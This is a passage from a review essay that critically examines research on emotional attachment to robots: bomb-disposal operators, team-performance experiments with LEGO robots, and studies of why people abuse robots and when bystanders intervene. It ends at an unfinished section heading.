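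Participants hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds after reading about Frank, 6.06 seconds after reading about the unnamed object, and 3.53 seconds without a story. A name was therefore not necessary for the effect. The evidence that each story increased hesitation is weak, because Darling and colleagues tested only for longer hesitation and both results barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither result would have passed in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction. The effect was clearer when the toy was motionless. Participants then hesitated for an average of 6.45 seconds across the two stories combined and 2.58 seconds without a story.

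Overall, the delay did not differ significantly between toys that had been moving and toys that had not. This does not support Carpenter's suggestion that movement helps people become attached to robots, but it is not strong evidence against it. A toy that scuttles at random is very different from a robot that moves to do a dangerous job, and some participants said they disliked bugs.

Darling and colleagues also tested whether the hesitation came from emotion. Participants completed a questionnaire on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those in the upper half hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average and those in the lower half for 3.55. Among people who saw a motionless toy, those with more empathic concern hesitated longer only if they had read a story about it. If they were just being more careful with other people's property, they should have hesitated longer even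 without a story. This is the best evidence in these experiments that sympathy for a robot can slow people down.

Riddoch and Cross asked people why they had hesitated and found that sympathy was only one of many causes. Thirty of the 65 said they were taking in the instruction, 25 were worried about breaking something expensive, and 18 were distracted by the mallet. Thirteen feared the robot might react, and seven were thinking about how to do the most damage. Only 16 said they felt a connection to Pepper, although 33 described it as having a social presence, a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. A researcher who measured only the delay could wrongly conclude that someone planning how to do the most damage was fond of the robot.

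Twenty participants described giving Pepper a light tap instead of the hard hit they had been told to give. Timing participants would not detect this kind of reluctance, the kind that would matter most in bomb disposal. An operator could send in a robot promptly but then, to protect it, handle the bomb too gently or withdraw the robot too early.

The delays alone would rarely matter in the field. In the invented example above, 20 minutes on the road carried a 0.2% chance of a death. If that risk is spread evenly, a five-second delay adds about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a death. A few seconds could be decisive if someone is watching and waiting to set off the bomb. Usually, though, reluctance would make a mission much more dangerous only if it changed what the operator did, not just how quickly they did it.

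### Choosing between robots and people

In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked participants whether, in a hypothetical situation, they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. Some participants first read a neutral story about the robot, while others read one that gave it human qualities, according to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a commentary on the research.

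In experiments by Nijssen and colleagues, participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice a robot when the story made it seem human. According to LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), many participants who read about a robot's emotional qualities said they would sacrifice injured people to spare it. In a second experiment, stories about a robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative.

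This experiment comes closest to Carpenter's worry, because participants weighed a robot's safety against human lives. But they had no bond with the robot, and the story described it as having experiences of its own. Someone who accepts that description has a moral reason to spare the robot, whether or not they are fond of it. The bomb-disposal technicians, by contrast, all defined their robots as mechanical tools. The experiment therefore shows more about what people think they owe to a robot with feelings than about how attachment affects someone who believes the robot has none.

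In *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen warned designers that a human-looking robot can provoke feelings that conflict with its purpose of helping people. *Caring About Robots* applies the point to bomb disposal and advises against painting a cute face on the robot. This precaution is sensible but would not remove the risk, because technicians named plain machines and told stories about them without encouragement from designers.

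None of these experiments used trained operators making decisions about their own robots, and none put a person in real danger. They may understate how reluctant an attached operator would be to risk a robot, because ten minutes with Nao or Pepper cannot produce the kind of bond that might form over months of dangerous work. But the participants may also have been more reluctant than a technician would be, since they had no training in setting their feelings aside and no teammate to protect.

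Training exercises would allow a better test without endangering anyone. Researchers could randomly assign operators either the robot they had driven for months or another of the same model. They could then record how often each operator held the robot back, how long the team stayed exposed and whether anyone left cover to recover the machine. Every team would need a spare, so that scarcity could not explain the result. Operators would also need to know that they would get a different robot the next day regardless, so that nobody protected a familiar machine just to avoid learning a new one. If operators still held back their own robots more often than unfamiliar ones, attachment would be the most likely explanation.

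## What attachment does to team performance and unity

Attachment could help a team whose robot is in no danger, because people who care about a robot might drive it more carefully and try harder for each other. It could also divide the team if people grow closer to their own robots than to their teammates. Most of the experimental evidence on both possibilities comes from Sangseok You and Lionel Robert, the information-systems researchers whose framework treats attachment as a step toward performance. In their experiments, pairs of people raced to move water bottles with small remote-controlled robots. Teams that were fonder of their robots finished faster, but the experiments do not establish that fondness was the reason. The evidence that bonds with robots divide a team is even weaker.

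### A race with two robots

*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2017) studied 57 teams, each with two people and two identical robots made from LEGO Mindstorms, a construction kit with motors. The 114 participants came from a university's pool of volunteers and were 23 years old on average. None knew their teammate beforehand.

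Each team had to move five small bottles of water along a cardboard course almost three metres long, steering around plastic cones. One person's robot took the bottles to a handover point, and the other person's robot took them from there to the finish. Participants could not touch the bottles or trade robots. Everyone received $20, and the three fastest teams in the experiment won a further $100, $40 and $20.

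You and Robert randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. In 14 teams, each member spent about eight and a half minutes assembling a head for their robot and fitting it to the body. This was meant to create robot identification, which means taking a robot into one's sense of self. In another 14 teams, the members chose a team name, put on basketball jerseys with the university's name, and dressed their robots in baby clothes that also had the university's name. This was meant to create team identification, which means seeing team membership as part of who one is. Another 14 teams did both activities, and 15 did neither.

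All the teams then practised by driving freely for two or three minutes and making two untimed deliveries. After the timed run, the experimenter told them how long they had taken. Participants filled in the attachment questionnaire only after hearing their time, rating statements such as "This robot is dear to me" from 1 to 5. You and Robert averaged the two members' ratings of their own robots to get one score per team.

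The average score was 2.82, just below the middle of the scale, so a team could count as relatively attached without being very fond of its robots. Participants never had to choose between their robot and an identical one, so the score measures warmth toward the robot but not whether anyone would have minded a replacement.

### What the coefficients mean

You and Robert estimated the links between the treatments, attachment and the results as path coefficients. A path coefficient is the expected change in one variable, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. Researchers choose the direction of each link before fitting the model, so a coefficient cannot show which variable is the cause.

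| Link in the model | Coefficient | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Building the robot's head → attachment | 0.31 | Half a point higher on the five-point scale |
| Team name and uniforms → attachment | 0.43 | 0.7 of a point higher on the same scale |
| Attachment → completion time | −0.34 | 17 seconds faster per standard deviation of attachment |
| Attachment → team viability | 0.47 | A third of a point higher on a six-point scale |

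The average time was 259 seconds, so 17 seconds is a modest but useful gain. Team viability is how much members want to keep working in the same team. All four links were statistically significant. You and Robert had also expected building and uniforms to strengthen each other's effect on attachment, but the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction and not significant.

You and Robert attribute the effect of building to self-extension, the idea Carpenter applied to bomb-disposal technicians. Builders did score higher than non-builders on a self-extension questionnaire (3.08 against 2.74 out of 5). To explain the effect of the uniforms, You and Robert compare the robot to a sports team's merchandise, which fans become attached to because it represents the team.

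The baby clothes complicate that explanation, because a robot in an infant's outfit may look endearing whether or not it represents a team. The name and uniforms raised people's identification with their team by about half a standard deviation and their attachment to the robots by nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. The estimates are imprecise, but if team identification were the only cause of the attachment, the effect on attachment should have been smaller than the effect on identification. Dressing the people but not the robots in some teams would have separated the explanations.

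### Whether attachment made the teams faster

You and Robert conclude that attachment improved performance. They reason that emotionally attached people feel more committed to the task, cooperate better and do more for each other. But they measured none of these, so the experiment does not show what attached teams did differently.

Success may also have produced the attachment rather than the reverse, and the correlation would look the same. People answered the attachment questions after learning their time. The experimenter never told them how other teams had done, but after two practice runs they could probably tell whether the timed run had gone well. A participant whose robot had just delivered the bottles smoothly had a reason to feel warmly toward it.

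Skill could also explain both. Someone who found the controls easy would tend to finish sooner and enjoy the robot more, even if enjoyment had no effect on their speed. You and Robert adjusted for experience with LEGO and knowledge of robotics and programming, but participants rated these themselves, and neither measures how well someone drives the robot.

Random assignment offers a better test. If building increases attachment and attachment increases speed, builders should have been faster, but the correlation between building and completion time was 0.00.

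This does not refute the theory, because the expected effect is small. Multiplying the two coefficients (0.31 × −0.34) gives about −0.11, or builders finishing about ten seconds sooner. With 57 teams, the chance of detecting such a difference is only about 12%, and an experiment would need around 700 teams to raise it to 80%. The one treatment aimed at each person's bond with their own robot therefore provides no evidence that attachment improves performance, and little evidence that it does not.

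Teams with the name and uniforms finished about 33 seconds faster than teams without them, judging by the correlation of −0.33. Because You and Robert assigned the uniforms at random, this is the experiment's best evidence that anything they did made teams faster. But by their coefficients, attachment accounts for only about 15 of the 33 seconds. The name and uniforms might also have made two strangers more willing to help each other, regardless of how they felt about the robots.

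This creates another problem for the main result, because uniformed teams were both fonder of their robots and faster. Fondness and speed would therefore be correlated across the experiment even if neither affected the other. You and Robert include no direct link from the uniforms to completion time in their theoretical model, so they attribute the whole connection between the two to attachment. Holding the uniforms constant, using their published correlations, reduces the coefficient for attachment from −0.32 to about −0.22, which is no longer statistically significant (p is about 0.12). This correction is rough because it omits their other control variables.

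The University of Michigan School of Information (2019) was much more confident in its news release about the experiment. It asked whether groups become attached to robots and whether such emotions affect performance, and answered "yes and yes". *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) cites the experiment for a different claim, that identifying with one's team helps performance when the team includes robots. The uniformed teams' faster times fit that claim better than they fit the claim about attachment.

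You and Robert could have reduced the uncertainty by asking about attachment after practice but before the timed run. They could also have had half the builders race with a robot that someone else had built, so that all the builders had the same assembly practice but only half raced with their own robot.

### Wanting to stay in the team

The link between attachment and viability is the strongest of the four, but it is partly a result of how the questionnaire was worded. For example, You and Robert asked participants how strongly they agreed that they would choose to stay in the team, "including the robots". Someone who likes the robot will tend to agree, even if they do not care about working with their teammate again. A question about the teammate alone would have shown whether attachment to a robot makes people want to stay with each other.

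Participants also rated attachment and viability in the same sitting, just after hearing their time, so a good result could have raised both ratings. Faster teams did report higher viability. As with speed, building a robot had almost no correlation with viability (0.05), while the name and uniforms had a clear one (0.33).

Members' desire to stay in a team, or team viability, is also a poor measure of how well the team performs. *Team Potency and Ethnic Diversity in Embodied Physical Action (EPA) Robot-Supported Dyadic Teams* (You, Ye and Robert, 2017) examined team potency, a team's shared belief that it can succeed, in 30 teams. In ethnically diverse teams, potency improved the performance of robot operators but lowered viability. Anything that makes members want to stay may therefore have no effect on their performance, or even accompany a decline.

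### When a robot is closer than a teammate

A bond with a robot could also weaken the bonds between the people on a team. Researchers who study human teams call a difference along which a team might split a "faultline". In a team of two engineers and two accountants, for instance, occupation is a potential faultline, and it is stronger if the engineers are men and the accountants are women. If the team splits, it forms subgroups whose members are closer to each other than to the rest of the team.

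*Subgroup Formation in Human–Robot Teams* (You and Robert, 2019) proposed that each person and their robot could form such a subgroup. It cited Carpenter's dissertation as evidence that attachment had made bomb-disposal teams less effective, although her interviews did not show this. The experiment used the same bottle race with 44 teams. Members of 15 teams built their robots' heads, 14 teams chose a name and matching T-shirts for themselves and their robots, and 15 did neither.

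People who identified more with their robots were more likely to be in a team with a subgroup. An increase of one standard deviation in robot identification multiplied the odds of a subgroup by about four, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.2 to 14. Team identification appeared to roughly halve the odds, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the data are compatible with a large protective effect or none. *Subgroup formation in human–robot teams* (You and Robert, 2023), the journal version, presents the association with team identification as a finding in its abstract without mentioning this uncertainty. It also adds a survey of 112 managers and employees.

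These estimates rest on very few cases. You and Robert do not state how many teams had a subgroup, but the fit statistics in the 2019 paper imply ten. Guessing that no team had one would be correct for about 77% of the teams. The full statistical model was correct for 80%, or one more team out of 44. A simpler model that used only the participants' robotics knowledge and LEGO experience did just as well.

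The analysis also appears to use questionnaire scores for identification instead of the conditions to which You and Robert randomly assigned the teams. A participant who said the robot was part of how they would describe themselves would probably also say they felt close to it. Closeness to the robot is half of the subgroup score, so the link between that score and robot identification is not surprising. Reporting how many subgroups formed in each condition would have been a more direct test.

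### How the subgroup score works

The score comes from a pilot with 15 teams, which Robert and You (2015), in *Subgroup Formation in Teams Working with Robots*, reported. Each participant rates statements such as "I feel close to this team member", once about the teammate and once about the robot. Robert and You average the two members' ratings and subtract closeness to the robots from closeness between the people:

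Difference = average closeness to teammate − average closeness to robot

A team gets a 1 and counts as having a subgroup if the difference is negative, and gets a 0 if it is zero or positive. This coding discards information, as four teams with invented ratings from 1 to 5 show.

| Team | Closeness to teammate (member 1, member 2) | Closeness to robot (member 1, member 2) | Difference between averages | Code |
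|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6, 4.6 | 4.7, 4.7 | −0.1 | 1 |
| B | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.5, 1.5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | −3.0 | 1 |
| D | 2.0, 4.6 | 4.0, 2.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Team A is close-knit and its members also love their robots, yet it gets the same code as Team C, whose members barely like each other. Team B counts as undivided although nobody in it feels close to anyone. One member of Team D is much closer to the robot than to the teammate, but the other member's ratings cancel this out.

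The score also cannot show whether people have become less close to each other. Suppose two teammates rate their closeness to each other at 4.0 throughout. If their fondness for their robots rises from 3.9 to 4.1, the team gains a subgroup by this measure, even though the people are as close as before. A manager worried that robots will divide a team needs to know whether closeness between people fell, and You and Robert do not report that separately.

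Robert and You said they reduced the score to two values because the pilot was preliminary. In 2019 You and Robert kept the coding, saying they wanted to know whether subgroups existed, not how strong they were. But their theory depends on strength, since they argue that weak subgroups can support members while strong ones divide the team. They could have analysed the original differences with no extra effort and kept much of the lost information.

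### Whether subgroups harmed the team

In the pilot, teams with a subgroup reported less team identification, lower viability and worse performance, with very large correlations (−0.62 to −0.75). These correlations are imprecise because the pilot had only 15 teams. They may also partly reflect how much the pair liked working together, since a pair who disliked it would score badly on every measure, including closeness.

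The 2019 experiment measured teamwork quality with statements such as "This team met or exceeded my expectations and fulfilled its overall objectives". Robert and You had used the same statement in the pilot to measure perceived performance, so the measure reflects how well people thought the team had done more than how they had treated each other.

Subgroups were associated with lower teamwork ratings mainly when robot identification was high. According to the published coefficients, when robot identification was one standard deviation above average, teams with a subgroup rated their teamwork about 0.6 of a point lower on the five-point scale than teams without one. When it was one standard deviation below average, they rated it about a quarter of a point higher. This pattern depends on differences among the ten or so teams that had a subgroup, so a few unusual pairs could have produced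 it.

You and Robert also report that subgroups improved teamwork quality when team identification was high, but their coefficients support a more modest conclusion. When team identification was one standard deviation above average, having a subgroup made almost no difference (0.05 of a point). When it was one standard deviation below average, having a subgroup went with a rating about 0.4 of a point lower. A strong team identity may therefore remove the harm from a subgroup, but there is little sign that it makes the subgroup an advantage.

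The effect on speed was uncertain. Teams with a subgroup took about 25 seconds longer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 seconds faster to 53 seconds slower. Teams that rated their teamwork higher finished faster, though finishing quickly may have led people to say that the race met their expectations. The University of Michigan School of Information says that subgroups harmed both teamwork quality and performance, but the experiment provides stronger evidence of harm to teamwork quality than to performance.

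### Trust in the robot and trust in the teammate

A third bottle-race experiment, reported in *Trusting Robots in Teams* (You and Robert, 2019), bears more directly on whether a bond with a robot weakens the bond with a human teammate. It used 54 teams and the same four conditions as the attachment experiment, and participants reported how much they trusted their teammate and both robots.

Building a robot increased trust in the robots from 2.42 to 2.76 on a five-point scale and left trust in the teammate almost unchanged, at 3.81 among builders and 3.79 among the others. The margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so a small loss of trust in the teammate is possible, but there is no sign of the trade-off between the two that the idea of human-robot subgroups suggests. Trust is not the same as closeness, but if building a robot had divided teammates, it would probably have reduced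 their trust in each other.

Teams that trusted their robots more also finished faster, with a coefficient of −0.27. You and Robert contrast this with trust in the teammate, which did not significantly predict speed. But its coefficient was −0.23, so the experiment gives little reason to think one kind of trust mattered more. Participants again learned their time before answering, and a quick run could have made them trust the robots more.

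Trust in a remote-controlled robot is partly trust in its driver. Participants rated their teammate's robot as well as their own, and the teammate's robot could only be as dependable as the teammate steering it. A high rating for that robot may therefore have reflected trust in the teammate.

### Whether the experiments share teams

The three experiments used almost the same task, robots and number of teams per condition, so some teams may appear in more than one of them.

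| Experiment | Teams | Built robots only | Name and uniforms only | Both | Neither | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 57 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 259 seconds |
| Subgroups | 44 | 15 | 14 | None | 15 | 262 seconds |
| Trust | 54 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 | Not reported |

Without the teams that received both treatments, the attachment experiment would have 43 teams, while the subgroup experiment has 44. The subgroup sample cannot just be those 43 teams, because it includes 15 teams that only built robots and the attachment experiment reports 14. You and Robert could still have drawn both samples from one larger set of teams and excluded different teams from each analysis. They describe the subgroup experiment as "part of a larger research project" but do not say whether it shares teams with the others.

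The uniforms also leave it unclear whether the sessions were separate. You and Robert describe jerseys in the attachment experiment and T-shirts in the subgroup experiment, which suggests that they were. But their trust paper mentions T-shirts in the introduction and jerseys in the description of the method, so the difference may only be in wording.

The three experiments and the pilot would cover 170 teams if no team appeared more than once. If some did, an unusual group of fast teams that liked their robots could have influenced several results, so it is safer to treat the papers as one programme of research than as independent confirmations.

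### Replication and robots that run themselves

No other laboratory appears to have repeated either the attachment or the subgroup experiment. Robert's publication list includes further work on robot teams, such as a 2016 paper on training and a 2022 paper on how attractive robots and team identification affect performance and viability, but both are also by You and Robert. The trust experiment is the closest to a replication, but it measured trust instead of attachment and may share teams with the original.

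Oberhofer (2025) ran an experiment with 18 teams of three people and one social robot. Trust within the group could increase trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which made them more likely to see it as part of their ingroup. On this account, good relations between people extend to the robot, whereas in You and Robert's subgroup theory, bonds between people compete with bonds to the robot. Oberhofer's experiment is too small to show which account is right, and it did not test whether attached teams perform better.

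You and Robert acknowledge that their results might not hold for autonomous robots. When a person drives the robot, the driver's extra care or effort directly affects how it moves, and the driver can take credit for its success. Attachment to an autonomous robot would have to improve performance in other ways, such as making people more patient with its errors or more willing to clear its path. It might also have different causes, since people may find it harder to experience a machine as part of themselves when they do not control it.

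Half an hour with a robot may also be too short to reveal either effect. A team that works with one robot for months may come to rely on it, tire of it or argue about who looks after it. Mitchell and Jeon's (2025) review of attachment to robots, *Exploring Emotional Connections*, found little systematic work on the mechanisms behind such bonds. Studies that follow working teams over time and measure attachment before each task would show whether fondness comes before good performance or follows from it.

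## Why people mistreat robots and when bystanders step in

Some people attack robots. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, report that people in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked around various countries. In 2017, a drunk man attacked a security robot in a California car park, leaving minor scratches. Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, quote a local who found the attack pathetic because the robot "doesn't even have any arms".

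The local was objecting to an unfair fight rather than to property damage. The attacks also look more like bullying than vandalism. People tend to kick robots, insult them and force their movements, much as they would mistreat a living creature, whereas a vandal might scratch a robot's paint or set fire to it. This fits the theory of computers as social actors, but the theory does not explain why a particular person mistreats a particular robot. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested them mostly on strangers.

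### Curiosity and testing limits

Abuse of robots in public places often starts as a test. According to Tan and colleagues, observers have seen people block a robot's sensors or hit its bumpers to get a reaction, and then become more violent.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused Robovie, a humanoid robot, in a shopping mall. Most thought the robot was more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings, as Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) report in *Pay Them No Mind*. Tan and colleagues add that children may bully robots for fun, out of curiosity or because others are doing it, even when they believe the robot could feel pain or stress.

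Seeing the robot as humanlike therefore did not stop these children from abusing it. It may even have made the robot more tempting to abuse, because a curious child can explore more with a machine that seems to notice what people do to it. The interviews cannot confirm this because they covered only children who had abused the robot, and the children in the mall who left it alone may have thought it just as humanlike. The children interviewed may also have cited curiosity because it is an easy excuse to offer an adult who asks about bad behaviour.

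Dražen Brščić and colleagues found it difficult to make a robot talk children out of abusing it, so they programmed it to escape. It moved away from people under 1.40 metres tall and toward nearby adults. Keijsers and colleagues describe such strategies as moderately successful but blunt. The method relies on adults who might object to the abuse, and it does not protect the robot if one of those adults is the abuser. It also does not make children kinder.

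### Obedience and apparent intelligence

Adults in laboratories rarely attack a robot unprompted, so researchers have often ordered them to. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot. Milgram had told participants to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who pretended to be in pain.

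In the robot version, 20 students and employees of a Dutch university taught word combinations to a robot with a moving face and arms. The experimenter told them to raise the voltage by 15 volts after each shock and to continue even if the robot refused. The robot shook harder as the voltage rose, begged them to stop and said the shocks hurt. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of the participants in Milgram's experiment.

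The comparison suggests that people have fewer qualms about hurting a robot than a person, though the two groups came from different countries and decades. It does little to explain what makes people want to hurt a robot, since the participants showed compassion for it and continued because the experimenter urged them to, like the people in the experiments described earlier who switched off iCat or prepared to hit Pepper.

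Bartneck and Hu then tested whether people would treat an intelligent robot more gently. They gave 25 design students a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy that moves toward light, and a flashlight to guide it. The "smart" version had both light sensors at their most sensitive, while the "stupid" version had one at its least sensitive and so had trouble reaching the light. After three minutes a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed over a hammer and told the student to kill the robot before it passed on its genes.

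The students hit the stupid robots about three times as often as the smart ones (p = 0.045), but the damage does not support the interpretation that they felt less sympathy for a stupid machine. Eight of the 11 stupid robots and nine of the 14 smart ones were in the two worst of five damage categories, which is not a significant difference. The number of hits is also not evidence of whether a student was cruel or reluctant. Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that a student who pitied the robot might have killed it with one hard blow to spare it suffering. Such a student might also have tapped it many times to limit the damage.

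Bartneck and Hu also used a formula based on the hits and broken pieces to identify which version each student had received, and it was right in 19 of the 25 cases (76%). They compare this with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but guessing "smart" every time would have been right in 14 cases (56%). They also derived the formula from the same 25 robots, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is. Hesitation before the first blow would have been a better measure, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of the sessions.

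Even if the effect is real, annoyance would explain it as well as low intelligence does, because the stupid robot was also worse at its task. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) later warned that experiments like this one, which order people to destroy simple, cheap robots, may measure obedience instead of abuse.

### Seeing no mind to hurt

People who hurt others often come to see their victims as less able to think and feel, which makes the harm easier to justify. Psychologists call this dehumanisation. Crediting a robot with the ability to think and feel is called mind attribution. If dehumanisation also applies to robots, people who attribute less of a mind to a robot should abuse it more.

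Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, measured how people verbally abused a virtual robot. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressive their responses were. How humanlike it was did not itself predict aggression, so giving a robot a more human face may not make people kinder to it.

Either factor in a correlation like this could cause the other. Someone who has just insulted a robot may decide that it has no feelings in order to justify the insult. Harm can also change what onlookers believe. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) found that people attributed more mind to robots they saw being harmed. A better test is to change what people believe about a robot and then see how they treat it, as Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel did in two experiments.

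In one study, 193 people read online about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Some first read that the robot had a personality and moods, while others read that it only appeared to have emotions. The first group condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale).

In the other experiment, 67 people read one of the same two kinds of description, then spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that drives around by itself and chirps. They praised and stroked Vector, but also scolded it, held it in the air and shook it upside down. Those who had read that Vector had a mind were more opposed to someone mistreating it repeatedly (3.98 versus 3.57 on a five-point scale).

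Afterwards each participant chose one of four reviews to display publicly beside the robot. Two were condescending, including one that said Vector "knows he's just a silly little robot". People who believed Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review. Those who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose one, and the odds roughly tripled for each extra point on the scale.

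Keijsers and colleagues conclude that believing a robot has a mind may change what people consider acceptable without changing what they do. The reviews are a doubtful measure of cruelty, though the conclusion may still be true. All four reviews were positive, and the other condescending one called Vector "an adorable robot companion". A participant who liked Vector might have picked it as affectionate teasing, much as bomb-disposal technicians joke about robots they are fond of. This would also explain why the people most opposed to mistreating Vector chose the condescending reviews more often.

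### Power and threat

Bullying usually involves a stronger party and a weaker one, and studies of people have found that feeling powerful makes it easier to dehumanise others. Keijsers and Bartneck therefore expected people who felt powerful to attribute less mind to the virtual robot and abuse it more. Feeling powerful did not change how much mind people attributed to the robot, and those who felt powerful abused the less humanlike robot significantly less than others did.

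One explanation is that the robot made people uneasy. They may have thought about robots taking jobs or making humans less special, and insulted the robot in response. Powerful people tend to be less sensitive to threats from outsiders, so feeling powerful could have calmed them.

Keijsers and colleagues tested this explanation with 217 people, who taught a Nao robot to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Some were "teachers" who decided the right answer, and others were "assistants" who had to follow an answer sheet. Everyone watched a video about robots, which for half of them ended with 20 seconds of warnings about job losses and uncontrolled AI. The robot was an online animation for 143 participants and a real Nao for the other 74.

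After each answer, participants set the robot's energy supply between 0 and 100. A low setting dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. The table shows the average energy they left the robot after a wrong answer, so a lower number means a harsher punishment.

| Robot | Teacher, warned | Assistant, warned | Teacher, not warned | Assistant, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animated | 47 | 38 | 39 | 43 |
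| Physical | 50 | 59 | 52 | 54 |

If power calms people who feel threatened, warned teachers should have been milder than warned assistants. They were about ten points milder with the animated robot but about nine points harsher with the physical one. Warned participants also did not report feeling more threatened, so whatever the warning changed may not have been their sense of threat. The finding that power reduces abuse is therefore not reliable, and nobody has a well-supported explanation for it.

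Participants were milder overall to the physical robot than to the animated one, by about 12 points if each condition counts equally. The robot's physical body may have caused this gap, but differences between the two groups of participants could also have caused some or all of it. The people who saw the animation were mostly Americans working online, with an average age of 40, while those who met the real Nao came from a New Zealand campus and averaged 28.

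Assistants who attributed more mind to the robot punished it less if they had not seen the warnings, but more if they had. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that an intelligent robot seems more dangerous to someone who has been thinking about robots taking over. The assistants rated the robot's mind only after punishing it, so the punishment may also have affected the rating. If the suggested explanation is right, though, telling a nervous team how clever its new robot is could lead the team to treat it worse.

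### People siding with each other

Other people can make someone treat a robot more harshly. In the games that Sebo and colleagues reviewed, groups were more competitive or greedier toward robots. Competing hard in a game is not abuse, though, and a player with a human partner may want to win more because the partner benefits too, even if they don't dislike the robot. These studies are therefore evidence that people favour each other over a robot, but only weak evidence that groups are cruel to robots.

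Copying may matter more. Tan and colleagues summarise research on bullying among people, which distinguishes five roles: the bully, assistants who join in, reinforcers who encourage the bully or provide an audience, defenders who help the victim, and outsiders who do nothing. The children who bullied robots because others were doing it were acting as assistants.

In a pilot session at Yale University, a robot knocked down a structure that an adult participant and a confederate had built together. The participant saw the confederate abuse the robot and then mildly mistreated it too. The researcher Marynel Vázquez, who described the session in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, concluded that people may stop helping a robot, and even turn against it, if its mistakes are bad enough. One participant is very little evidence, and that person may have been copying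 the confederate as well as reacting to the robot's mistake. The researchers then made the robot's mistakes less drastic, so the main experiment could not test the idea.

### What witnesses do

When someone in a team abuses a robot, a teammate often sees it and may ignore it, join in or help the robot. Tan and colleagues studied this with 48 adults, each paired with a confederate, a 24-year-old man posing as another participant. The robot was Cozmo, a small toy that has an expressive face and makes sounds but does not speak. After a warm-up game, the two people took turns at a test of the Braille they had learned, while the experimenter waited outside.

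The confederate answered several questions wrongly and took it out on Cozmo. At first he only insulted it, calling it a "stupid toy". Later he lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over.

Tan and colleagues varied how the robot, Cozmo, reacted to answers and to abuse. For half the participants, Cozmo was "empathetic" and acted happy after correct answers and sad after wrong ones. For the other half, it was "indifferent" and did not react to the answers. When abused, Cozmo either ignored the abuse, showed sadness and then shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad at first and angry later. There were six conditions with eight people in each.

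Of the 48 people, 27 mildly discouraged the confederate, for instance by asking why he was angry, but none told him outright to stop. Sixteen moved the robot during the test. After he knocked Cozmo over, 45 people set it upright. Of these, 38 did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had left the room.

Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which children spontaneously helped one another in 20 to 25% of bullying episodes. The proportion who helped in their own study looks high by comparison, but picking up a toy carries almost no risk, while a child who confronts a bully may become the next victim. Tan and colleagues note that the confederate posed little threat to the participants.

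Many people also had practical reasons for helping. Tan and colleagues sorted people's explanations for setting the robot upright or intervening into categories, and an answer could fit more than one. The most common explanation was feeling bad for the robot, with 18 answers, and 11 answers were about the abuse being wrong. But 44 of the 84 classified answers were about getting the robot to work, helping the experiment, avoiding damage, keeping things tidy or stopping an annoying noise. A team might therefore protect a robot it needs, even if nobody on the team likes the robot.

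### Why people's accounts did not match the video

Of the 48 people asked whether they had intervened, 27 said yes and 21 said no, but their answers often did not match the video. Ten of the 27 had not moved or touched the robot during the test or said anything to discourage the abuse, while nine of the 21 had made at least one discouraging remark. If setting the robot upright does not count as intervening, at most 29 of the 48 answers (60%) matched the video.

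The two measures even gave opposite answers about which robot people helped more.

| Measure | Indifferent robot | Empathetic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the robot during the test | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Said they had intervened | 10 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Tan and colleagues think people felt free to move the indifferent robot out of the way because it had no clear role in the test. The empathetic robot reacted to every answer and had to be upright to do so. Picking it up may therefore have felt like helping it rather than clearing it away.

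Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, 19 had picked up the robot, so people clearly disagreed about whether that counted as intervening. A questionnaire about robot abuse at work would have the same problem unless it asked about specific acts, such as speaking to the abuser, moving the robot or telling a manager.

People who said they had not intervened often gave social reasons. Five felt it was not their place to tell someone how to treat an object, and three did not want to correct a stranger. Five saw no need to act. One person feared "being judged for caring about the robot". This fear could keep a whole team quiet if each member privately disliked the abuse but assumed the others would laugh.

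People rated the insults as worse when Cozmo shut down in response (6.63 out of 7) than when it got sad and angry (5.13) or ignored the abuse (5.06). They also reported more distress after a shutdown than after an emotional response. Tan and colleagues conclude that shutting down seemed the most effective way of motivating people to help, but they found no difference in how many people intervened. With only 16 people for each response, they could have missed a moderate difference, and so many people set the robot upright that there was little room for a difference on that measure.

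An angry robot may even discourage bystanders from stepping in. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because it seemed able to defend itself. All five answers that described the robot as annoying came from people whose robot had sounded sad or angry.

### When other robots look sad

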